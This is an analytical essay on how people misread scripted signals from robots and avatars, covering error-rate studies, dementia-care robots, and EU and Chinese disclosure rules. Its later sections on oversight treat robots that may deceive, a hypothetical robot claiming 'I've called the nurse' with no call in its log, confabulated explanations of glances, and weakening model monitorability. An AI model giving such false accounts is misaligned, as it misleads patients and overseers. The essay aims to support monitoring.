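No study appears to have measured how often, in general, people are wrong when they read intentions into decoupled signals. Most experiments test whether a cue changes people's judgement, not whether the judgement was true. The experiments are also hard to combine. In their systematic review, *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke note that researchers vary considerably in how they describe and study the phenomenon.

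Someone who wanted to score the guess "it is annoyed" would have to know whether the language model was annoyed, and researchers disagree about whether language models have such states at all. The cause of a signal is easier to establish, but an error rate also requires knowing how many people noticed the signal and inferred something from it:

share who misread = share who notice × share of those who infer a state × share of those inferences with the wrong cause

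For a purely scripted signal the last term is 100%, so the answer depends on the first two, which experiments seldom measure.

Kopecka and Such came close to measuring the second term. The explanations that people expected from a household robot referred to mental capacities 64% of the time for the wheeled machine, 72% for Nao and 74% for the lifelike Nadine. The coding was generous, and such figures also depend on how researchers ask. In earlier work by Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese, people who were asked outright attributed mental capacities only to robots above a certain degree of human likeness. Kopecka and Such suggest that people may attribute a mind automatically but hesitate when they have to say so. Direct and indirect questions could therefore produce very different shares of "misled" people in the same group.

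### The seven cases compared

| Case | Origin of the signal | What people inferred | Is there a known cause? | Nearest thing to an error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameca's glance | Script that filled a wait | Irritation, dishonesty | Probably; only the maker's account | None |
| Alice's early turn | Side effect of scheduling | Hurt pride, as a joke | Yes, the developers traced it | None; nobody recorded what the man thought |
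| Delayed replies | Phone link, edited silence or timer | Inattention, lying, thought | Yes, researchers set the delay | 43 of 140 people who noticed a chatbot's delay described it as thinking or processing |
| Guessing game | Script tied to the right answer | Which object the robot had picked | Yes | 60% to 68% misjudged where the robot had looked |
| Nexi's gestures | Hidden operator, gestures assigned at random | Untrustworthiness | Yes | None; only ratings and tokens |
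| Virtual speaker | A second language model's choice, animated by hand | Sarcasm, warmth, hidden distress | Yes | None; most viewers picked the friendlier face as intended |
| Emo-H2A | The language model's hidden state | An emotion | Yes for the expression; any feeling is disputed | 14.5% named the wrong expression |

The numbers in the last column cannot be averaged, because they count different mistakes. In the guessing game, people misjudged the direction of a glance. With Emo-H2A, they misnamed facial expressions, and Liu and colleagues found that viewers confused fear with surprise and sadness with disgust. Viewers made the same mistakes with the hand-tuned poses, so the robot's motors and skin probably caused them. Only the chatbot figure counts people who gave a wrong explanation of the machine's behavior, and some of those 43 may not have meant anything mental by "processing", which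 is a vague word.

### Why a shift in ratings is not a percentage

Suppose that a cue lowers an average rating. If p is the share of people whose rating changed and d is the average change among them, then

average shift = p × d

An experiment that reports only the average gives one equation with two unknowns. In the second study by Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, a sarcastic face lowered the rating of positive emotion by 0.41 points among 39 viewers. All of these would produce that result:

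| Viewers who changed their rating | Average change |
|---|---|
| 39 (100%) | 0.41 points |
| 16 (41%) | 1 point |
| 8 (21%) | 2 points |

Individual ratings would narrow this down, but p would still not be the share of people misled. A viewer who gives a lower rating because the animated woman looks sarcastic has read the animation correctly. That viewer is mistaken only if they also believe that somebody felt contempt, and the rating scale did not measure that belief.

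The same problem affects results that already come as percentages. In the first study, 88% of viewers picked the friendly face over the sarcastic one as having the more positive attitude. They had to pick one, so someone who thought an animated figure has no attitude would have been counted with everyone else.

A shift in observers' judgments also doesn't show that they became less accurate unless we know how accurate they were to begin with. Four gestures by the robot Nexi lowered people's trust in it compared with ordinary gestures, but nobody established how much trust it deserved. If the comparison group trusted Nexi too much, the four meaningless gestures accidentally moved people closer to the right level of trust.

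A very small p-value also doesn't show how many observers were wrong. *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018) found that pauses in a robot's movement made it seem less confident (F(1,163) = 45.60, p < 0.0001) and less competent. This is strong evidence that the ratings changed, but the F statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, and neither it nor the p-value gives the number of participants who misread the robot. Participants' comments suggested that the pauses made the robot look as if it was "planning", but the researchers had added the pauses.

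### Robots whose signals had a right answer

Researchers can count errors if they decide beforehand what a signal means. Chi, Rébola and Malle (2026), in *What Does a Meow Mean?*, did this with a robot cat for older people who live alone. It meows and purrs, and a collar with coloured lights and a small screen shows icons such as a pill or a glass of water. In an online experiment, 315 people over 65 imagined nine situations, saw the cat's signal in each, and wrote down what it might be trying to communicate. Some had both sounds and icons, and others had only one of the two. These are the shares who got the message right in five of the situations:

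| Intended message | Sound and icon | Icon only | Sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me check" (asked about the doorbell) | 92% | 91% | 96% |
| Enjoyment of being petted | 83% | 79% | 88% |
| Time for your medicine | 62% | 85% | 41% |
| Time to drink something | 47% | 67% | 20% |
| "Hello" (on being picked up) | 7% | 13% | 6% |
| Median of all nine | 62% | 70% | 41% |

With every signal switched on, 38% of people misread the typical message. Adding natural cat sounds to the icons lowered accuracy overall, mostly when the cat started the exchange. A meow before a picture of pills, for example, gives the listener one more thing to interpret.

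Chi and colleagues describe two situations as design failures, and these have the lowest and highest scores in the table. When the cat "said hello", most people thought it was enjoying itself. The researchers agree in hindsight that this was the better reading, so the 93% error rate reflects a mistake by the designers. At the doorbell, people took "let me check" as a statement about whether someone was at the door. This failed signal still scored over 90%, presumably because the scoring accepted any clearly defensible answer. Error rates of this kind measure how often observers disagree with the designer, and they depend on how much disagreement the scorers count as an error.

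Practice helped, but less when the signals were poor. Participants went through the situations twice without feedback, each time rating how likely six possible meanings were. In the second round, people given both sounds and icons favoured the intended meaning by a further 35 points on average, and people given only sounds favoured it by a further 11. When the cat started the exchange, the sound-only group barely improved.

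A robot's next movement is a firmer truth than a designer's intention, because anyone can wait and see what it does. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short clips of Spot, a four-legged robot, near pedestrians. Each person watched ten clips, chose the robot's next action from six options (one of them "other"), and rated their confidence from 1 to 7:

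| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 14% | about 4.7 |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | about 44% | about 4.2 |
| Lights | about 58% | not stated |
| Speech | about 82% | above 5.5 |
| Text on the robot | about 88% | above 5.5 |

Random choice among six options would be right 17% of the time, so people who saw no signal did no better than guessing. Yet their confidence was above the middle of the scale, and slightly higher than that of people who saw the body movements, who were right three times as often. Observers' confidence is therefore little help in estimating how often they are wrong. When signals contradicted each other, people were no less confident than when there was no signal.

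The 56% error rate is for body movements that Cohen and colleagues designed to match what Spot was about to do. The researchers had not optimised these movements, so better ones might produce fewer errors. Text and speech may also work better in the study's videos than on a noisy street.

These figures give a further reason not to expect a general error rate. Suppose that Spot announces nine out of ten actions in text and one through body movement. People would be wrong about

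0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 56% ≈ 16%

of the time. If the proportions were the other way round, the same people would be wrong about the same robot 52% of the time. A rate for "robots" or "avatars" would mostly reflect which signals the researchers had chosen to include.

People can also be wrong about what they have just watched a robot do. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, told 326 people that a robot arm would put a disposable water bottle in the bin. In one video it threw away a reusable thermos instead, and 42% of those who watched judged this a success. Only about 29 people watched each video, so the true share could be from about a quarter to three fifths.

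Participants then bet $2 of their pay on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss. Betting avoids part of the problem with ratings, since a person who bets on the robot presumably gives it at least an even chance, and researchers can count such people. The researchers combined each bet with the person's confidence to give a score from −5 to 5. This score fell by an average of 2.46 points after a video in which the arm froze for 15 seconds.

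But in every video a person was operating the arm by remote control and had frozen it on purpose, which the participants did not know. Anyone who blamed the freeze on faulty software was wrong about its cause, even if they described the video accurately. The 42% covers only mistakes about which object went in the bin. The experiment did not measure how often participants were wrong about why the arm moved as it did, and that error rate could have been far higher.

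### A robot seal that seemed affectionate

Outside the laboratory, some of the clearest reports of people reading feelings into robots come from dementia care. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 studies with 558 participants who had dementia. One, a Canadian study by Hung and colleagues, describes a man called Max with Paro, a furry robot seal. Paro looked back at him with wide eyes, cooed and nodded. "Oh man, you like me?" Max asked. After Paro cooed again and wagged its flippers, Max decided that it did, cheered, and held up his palm to it.

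Staff encouraged Max to think that the robot liked him. A member of staff had introduced Paro as a social robot with sensors in its whiskers that responds when people talk to it, but staff also told him "I think it likes you" and asked what he thought it was trying to say. Max was right that the robot was reacting to him, but nothing in the account suggests that affection caused the reaction.

Other participants read meaning into robots that were doing nothing. One thought a robot called Miro might be "sick" when it was switched off. Another described an unresponsive robot dog as "dead, poor old sod", and a resident remarked on how saggy the humanoid Pepper looked in sleep mode.

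The review gives no percentage of people who were deceived. It relies on what researchers or carers wrote down about people's remarks and behaviour, and people do not always believe what they say. In a study by Marchetti and colleagues, a woman greeted a robot with "Hello little dog", stroked its nose, and then said that it "could easily be a regular one". She seems to have known that it was not a regular dog, and was probably playing along. Wang and colleagues conclude that current definitions of robotic deception make it hard to tell when deception occurs and to what extent. They want to separate false beliefs from emotional engagement, which can look the same to an observer.

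What staff say about the robot also matters. Thirteen of the 26 studies reported how the people running the sessions talked about it. In five, someone kept up the illusion that the robot was alive, and in eight, someone explained that it was a machine or stayed neutral. Carers have a reason to keep up the illusion, since many of the studies reported better mood and less loneliness, though few tested these changes statistically. None of the studies reported a debriefing.

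### Jung's objection

Counting errors makes sense only if there is something to be wrong about. The roboticist Malte Jung questions whether there is in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026), which argues against treating social life as a series of guesses about hidden mental states. Jung identifies three assumptions behind that approach: that meaning travels from an inner state out into behaviour, that understanding others requires inference, and that a passive observer has everything needed to work out what a behaviour means.

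Drawing on research into conversation, Jung argues that people produce meaning together as they respond to each other. A raised hand, for example, is only a potential greeting until the other person treats it as one. On this view, marking Max's answer as wrong would be a mistake. He was taking part in a friendly exchange with the staff and the seal, but a researcher who scores his answer treats him as a spectator trying to decode signals.

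The objection does make the error rates less convincing. Chi, Cohen, Violette and their colleagues all showed people recordings or animations, so none of the participants could answer the robot, touch it or ask what it meant. People who can do so might correct a first impression within seconds. The cat's greeting also fits Jung's account well. If nearly everyone takes a signal for enjoyment and responds accordingly, there is little reason to insist that it means "hello" because its designers labelled it that way.

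However, taking part in the conversation can also make a mistake harder to detect. A visitor might ask a robot, "Why did you look away just now?" The question goes to the language model, which did not move the eyes and usually has no record of what they did. It can still write a plausible answer, such as "Sorry, I was thinking about what you said." If the visitor accepts this answer, they will have a false explanation for the glance.

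Whatever a signal comes to mean between two parties, an observer can still ask what caused it. Khalastchi describes a robot that went to fetch coffee along an office corridor just after a cleaner had mopped it, and the cleaner was unhappy about the tracks. As a social event this was rude, and people can say so without a theory of the robot's mind. But if the cleaner had concluded that the robot looked down on cleaning, that would have been a claim about why it drove there. The developers could have answered that claim by explaining that the robot had no means of detecting a wet floor. Their software let them check such claims by inspecting which events had occurred and which program had responded.

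Jung would probably accept much of this. Jung says that inferring mental states is still valuable and explains some situations, though fewer than roboticists assume. One of the paper's examples even supports caution about robots. Jung suggests understanding "thank you" as the response a kind gesture calls for, rather than as the product of inner gratitude. Someone who accepts that has no reason to infer gratitude when a robot says "thank you."

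Which question matters more depends on what a person needs from the robot. A visitor asking a reception robot for directions doesn't need to know why it nodded. A patient deciding whether to rely on a robot's promise to call a nurse needs to know what the software will do, because a nod doesn't make the software place the call, even if both sides treat the nod as a promise.

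## What human overseers can learn by watching

A ward manager might watch a hospital robot promise to call a nurse, and judge from its face and manner whether it is honest, how sure it is, or whether it is about to do harm. Operators and ordinary users make the same kind of judgement. This oversight by watching is a narrow form of monitoring. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute defines a system's "monitorability" as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from "its actions, outputs, and other available evidence". Someone watching a robot usually has only the actions and outputs, many of which embodiment software may have produced.

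### One glance and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a belief after seeing a cue:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable a cue is if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Suppose an overseer believes that 5% of a robot's answers are deceptive, which is odds of 1 to 19. The robot looks to the side before it answers, and the overseer thinks this is three times as likely before a deceptive answer as before an honest one. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 19, so the probability of deception rises to 3/22, or about 14%.

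But suppose a script makes the robot look aside during every wait, and every answer involves a wait. In 1,000 answers, the look then comes before all 50 deceptive ones and all 950 honest ones. The true likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability should stay at 5%. Other cues with the same origin lead to other errors:

| What the overseer notices | Ratio the overseer assumes | Overseer's estimate | Correct estimate |
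|---|---|---|---|
| A sideways look | 3 | 14% | 5% |
| A pause and a sideways look | 3 × 3 = 9 | 32% | 5% |
| A scripted smile | 1/3 | 1.7% | 5% |

The 32% comes from counting one event twice. Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the cues are independent, meaning that a pause does not make a look more likely among honest answers or among deceptive ones. Here the wait causes both the pause and the look. Even if long pauses were three times as likely before deceptive answers as before honest ones, a look that always came with them would add no information, and the right figure would be 14%.

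The smile produces false reassurance and the look produces a false alarm, but the mistake is the same. In each case the overseer assigns a ratio other than 1 to a movement that would have happened anyway. Whether this leads to a bad decision depends on what is at stake. If checking an answer costs c minutes and a missed deception costs L minutes, a check is worthwhile when the probability of deception is above

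c / L

Suppose a check takes one minute and the chance of deception is 5%. If a missed deception wastes ten minutes, checking is worthwhile only when that chance is above 10%, so the overseer should not check, but does because of the look. If it wastes 30 minutes, the threshold falls to 3.3%, and the overseer skips a worthwhile check because of the smile. Both mistakes waste half a minute per answer on average. The false alarm is easier to discover because the overseer checks and usually finds nothing wrong, whereas nobody checks after a false reassurance.

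A scripted look can be slightly more or less common before deceptive answers than before honest ones. Suppose the script runs only when a wait exceeds one second, and the language model tends to reason for longer before it deceives. If 60% of deceptive answers and 50% of honest ones take that long, the ratio is 1.2, and seeing the look raises the probability of deception from 5% to 5.9%. All of that information comes from the delay, which an overseer could measure better with a stopwatch. An overseer couldn't guess the 1.2 from experience with people. They would have to count how often the look came before deceptive and honest answers, using answers that someone later checked, and count again whenever an update changed the robot's timing.

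### Movements and completed actions

An operator with an emergency stop who sees a robot arm swinging towards a child should react without first working out whether the command came from the language model, a navigation program or a hidden person. Position, speed, force and completed actions are real whatever caused them. Alice did turn away from the man it had invited to play, even though it was not hurt.

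Some of these facts are easier to see than others. An observer may not notice that a robot is using too much force until the cup cracks, whereas a sensor in the robot's wrist can measure the force as it builds. People also misjudge actions they have just watched, like the viewers who failed to notice that a robot had thrown away the wrong object.

People watching a robot can judge better than software whether an action still makes sense. Everyone in the room could see that it was pointless for Alice to announce a visitor who was already there. Khalastchi calls an action that succeeds after its purpose has expired a "moot success", and a log that records only whether the robot carried out each task would show it as a success.

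### Records of what caused an expression

To find out why a robot looked away, an overseer needs a record from the software. A model's own account of its reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so Khalastchi ranks it below timestamps, tool calls (the commands a model sends to other programs), changes in the system's state, and records of when a safety check allowed or blocked an action. Khalastchi also recommends identifying who or what proposed each important action, which program decided on it, and which one carried it out.

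A glance rarely counts as an important action, but the same record would settle most arguments about one. This invented log covers a two-second wait:

| Seconds | Program | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Turn detector | The person has finished speaking |
| 0.1 | Controller | Transcript sent to the language model; state changed to "waiting" |
| 0.1 | Gaze script | Look up and left, triggered by "waiting" |
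| 2.1 | Language model | First text received |
| 2.3 | Speech synthesiser | Voice starts |
| 2.3 | Gaze script | Look back at the person, triggered by "speaking" |

An overseer with this log can see that the change to "waiting" started the glance before the language model had returned anything. Engineered Arts could have supported its explanation of Ameca's side-eye with six lines like these.

The overseer can't tell from the log alone whether the answer was honest, but can compare the robot's words with its tool calls. Suppose the hospital robot says "I've called the nurse" and the log contains no call. If a missing call accompanies 40% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones (again, invented figures), the ratio is 40 and the probability of deception rises from 5% to 68%. The remaining 32% is the probability of an innocent failure, such as the model writing the sentence without checking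 that the call had gone through. In either case, the overseer knows that the patient still needs a nurse.

Producing records like these takes work. Khalastchi's consortium had to write and synchronise all the connections between programs that made its robots' behaviour traceable. A robot in a public place would also record conversations with people who did not expect a record to be kept. Leaving what people said out of a log of expressions and their triggers would reduce that problem.

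A language model's written reasoning can contain things that a log of movements would not, such as a plan to mislead the user. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as now common for one language model to review another's tool calls, outputs and reasoning. However, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Even faithful reasoning cannot explain a glance that a separate script produced, because the reasoning comes from the language model.

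### When expressions help

People work better with a robot whose expressions are tied to something real, which is a good argument against removing the expressions to prevent misreading. Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* with Leonardo, an expressive humanoid that ran autonomously and did not speak. Participants taught it the names of three coloured buttons by pointing and talking, then had it switch them all on.

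For half of the participants, Leonardo looked at whatever button they pointed to, provided its vision system had recognised the gesture. If its speech recogniser failed, it shrugged and looked confused. For the others, it stared straight ahead while they taught it. It still nodded or shook its head when asked a direct question, and looked at a button before pressing it. The researchers analysed videos of 18 people, nine in each group:

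| Errors during the task | Average time with expressive cues | Average time without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 64 s | 82 s |
| 2 to 4 | 119 s | 184 s |
| 5 or more | 118 s | 401 s |
| All participants | 101 s | 175 s |

The cues saved the most time when things went wrong. A participant who wanted to teach the robot, Leonardo, the blue button but saw its gaze stuck on the red one would quickly name the red one instead. Without the cues, people discovered such an error only later, when they asked the robot to do something with the button. When speech recognition failed, they could not tell whether Leonardo was slow, had missed its turn or had not understood. Many looked hard into its eyes for a response, though its software was not going to produce one.

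The study is small, and Breazeal and colleagues report no significance test for the times. Participants also found the expressive robot easier to understand, but the reported p-values of about 0.05 hold only for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.09 and 0.10. Unlike the other version, the expressive robot also blinked, shifted its posture and moved its gaze about to look alive, regardless of what it had recognised. The experiment can't separate the effects of these movements from those of the informative ones. Still, the account of how people caught errors is convincing, because the researchers could see on video what the robot looked at and what the person did next.

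In one session, the robot Leonardo nodded for no reason just after a participant had named a button. The participant took the nod as confirmation and needed longer than usual to realize that the robot had not learned the name.

Leonardo's useful expressions came from its speech and vision software. A talking robot could do the same, for example by looking puzzled whenever its speech recogniser had low confidence in a transcript. The look would be a decoupled signal, and the language model might still write a confident answer. But someone who inferred that the robot hadn't heard them properly would be right, for the right reason, and could repeat the question before the wrong answer arrived. For an overseer, a known and steady cause matters more than whether that cause is the language model. Even a face driven by the model's hidden state mostly reveals the tone of the coming words.

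### Remedies and what they cost

A plainly mechanical waiting signal, such as a light that pulses while the system works, would probably have prevented the headlines about Ameca. But such a light seems less lifelike, as the spinner over Alex's head did, and it has to stand for several conditions. Leonardo's participants needed to know whether the robot was busy, had heard nothing or had failed to understand, and they could not have told which from a single pulsing light. Three different signals would let people tell these conditions apart, but people have to learn them, and a first-time visitor has no time to. Short text such as "working on an answer" needs no learning if the person can see and read it.

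Better records depend on a *shared clock*, a common time reference that every program uses to timestamp its events. Suppose the gaze program's clock runs half a second ahead of the controller's. A glance that began 0.2 seconds before the model's first output will appear in the combined log 0.3 seconds after it, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the output triggered the glance. Synchronising computers inside one robot is routine. A language model in a distant data centre is harder to include, but the robot can record on its own clock when each request left and when the reply came back. These records show the total wait, but not how much of it was due to the network and how much to the model. A shared clock also makes it easier to apply an ordering rule like the one proposed for Alice, though the rule must be specified separately.

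Developers could label scripted expressions, perhaps with a small icon on an avatar's screen. In a system like Tokkio, the icon would be on almost all the time, and people would soon stop noticing it. If developers labelled only some of the scripts, viewers might assume that every unlabelled smile was sincere. The labels would be more useful on an operator's display, next to the log, where someone can look up an expression after it has caused concern. Ashok and colleagues make a related point about transparency in general, that a designer who tries to inform people, for instance with speech and a screen, may only overload them.

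A simpler measure is to tell the language model about its body. None of the ten published prompts that Ashok and colleagues examined disclosed to the user that a language model was involved. Their proposed template has sections for what the robot can sense and do, and for what it should disclose about its limits. In a sentence or two, a developer could add that other software moves the robot's eyes. When a visitor asks why it looked away, the model could then answer "My eyes move automatically while I wait" instead of inventing a train of thought. Unless the model also receives the log, its answer about a particular glance may still be wrong.

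Training would help some observers. Telling people to ignore a suspect's delay removed less than half of its effect on their verdicts, so a warning alone is probably not enough. A more thorough exercise would show operators short clips of their own robot, ask them what caused each expression, and then show them the log. That might teach them which cues to discount, but the lesson would apply only to that version of that robot, and visitors would never get the training. Training could also lead operators to dismiss everything the robot's body does, including a sudden stop that means a sensor has detected an obstacle.

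Designers can also make the robot look less like a person, but Alice had no face and still seemed to sulk. Removing the face takes away eye rolls and sideways glances, but posture, timing and words remain. It also takes away the gaze that helped Leonardo's partners catch mistakes.

For most robots, the log and the shared clock seem the best place to start, since they leave the user's experience unchanged and make every other remedy easier to test. However, they help only after the event. For the person in the conversation, the most useful change would be to reserve a few expressions for conditions the software can detect. This would make the robot less lively, because a designer who keeps a frown for failed speech recognition can't also use it to make the robot look thoughtful.

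### Disclosure rules in the EU and China

Neither the EU nor China requires developers to disclose which program produced an expression. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It probably is obvious with a humanoid robot on a stage. Some of the reporters in Geneva wrote that Ameca seemed irritated, even though they knew it was a machine.

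Article 50 also covers software that recognises emotions from a person's face, but it doesn't address how people read a robot's face. The Act separately bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A sales avatar designed to fake a look of reluctance might fall under that ban if the harm were serious enough, but a script that fills a wait almost certainly would not.

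China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to "sustained emotional interaction" through text, images, audio or video, but not to task-oriented services such as customer support, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). A hotel's booking avatar would normally be exempt. The rules also cover only services that imitate a human personality, way of thinking and style of communication, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所). That probably exempts a robot seal too, even if it seems affectionate.

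Providers covered by the rules must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, and must remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The rules also forbid psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions, which could apply to an avatar's facial expressions as well as its words. Providers must keep logs, but none of the 32 articles mentions facial expression, gaze or the timing of replies, so a provider could comply without recording what made an avatar smile.

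China's labelling rules come closer to covering an avatar's face. *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法* (2025), issued by the internet regulator 国家互联网信息办公室 and three other bodies, covers AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. It distinguishes labels that users can readily perceive from labels hidden in a file's data. A visible label identifies content as AI-generated but does not distinguish the source of an avatar's words from the source of its glances. A developer could conveniently record the source of each expression in the hidden label.

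In April 2026, the regulator also published draft rules on "digital humans". GDN Online reported that they would require a prominent label on all virtual human content. *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) reports that the draft defines digital humans as figures in non-physical environments, so the rules would not apply to a robot's physical face. The legal scholar Chen Bing wrote in August that the definition includes figures controlled by a real person as well as those controlled by software (陈, 2026, *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*). An avatar would therefore carry the same "digital human" label whether its smile came from a script, a second model or a hidden operator.
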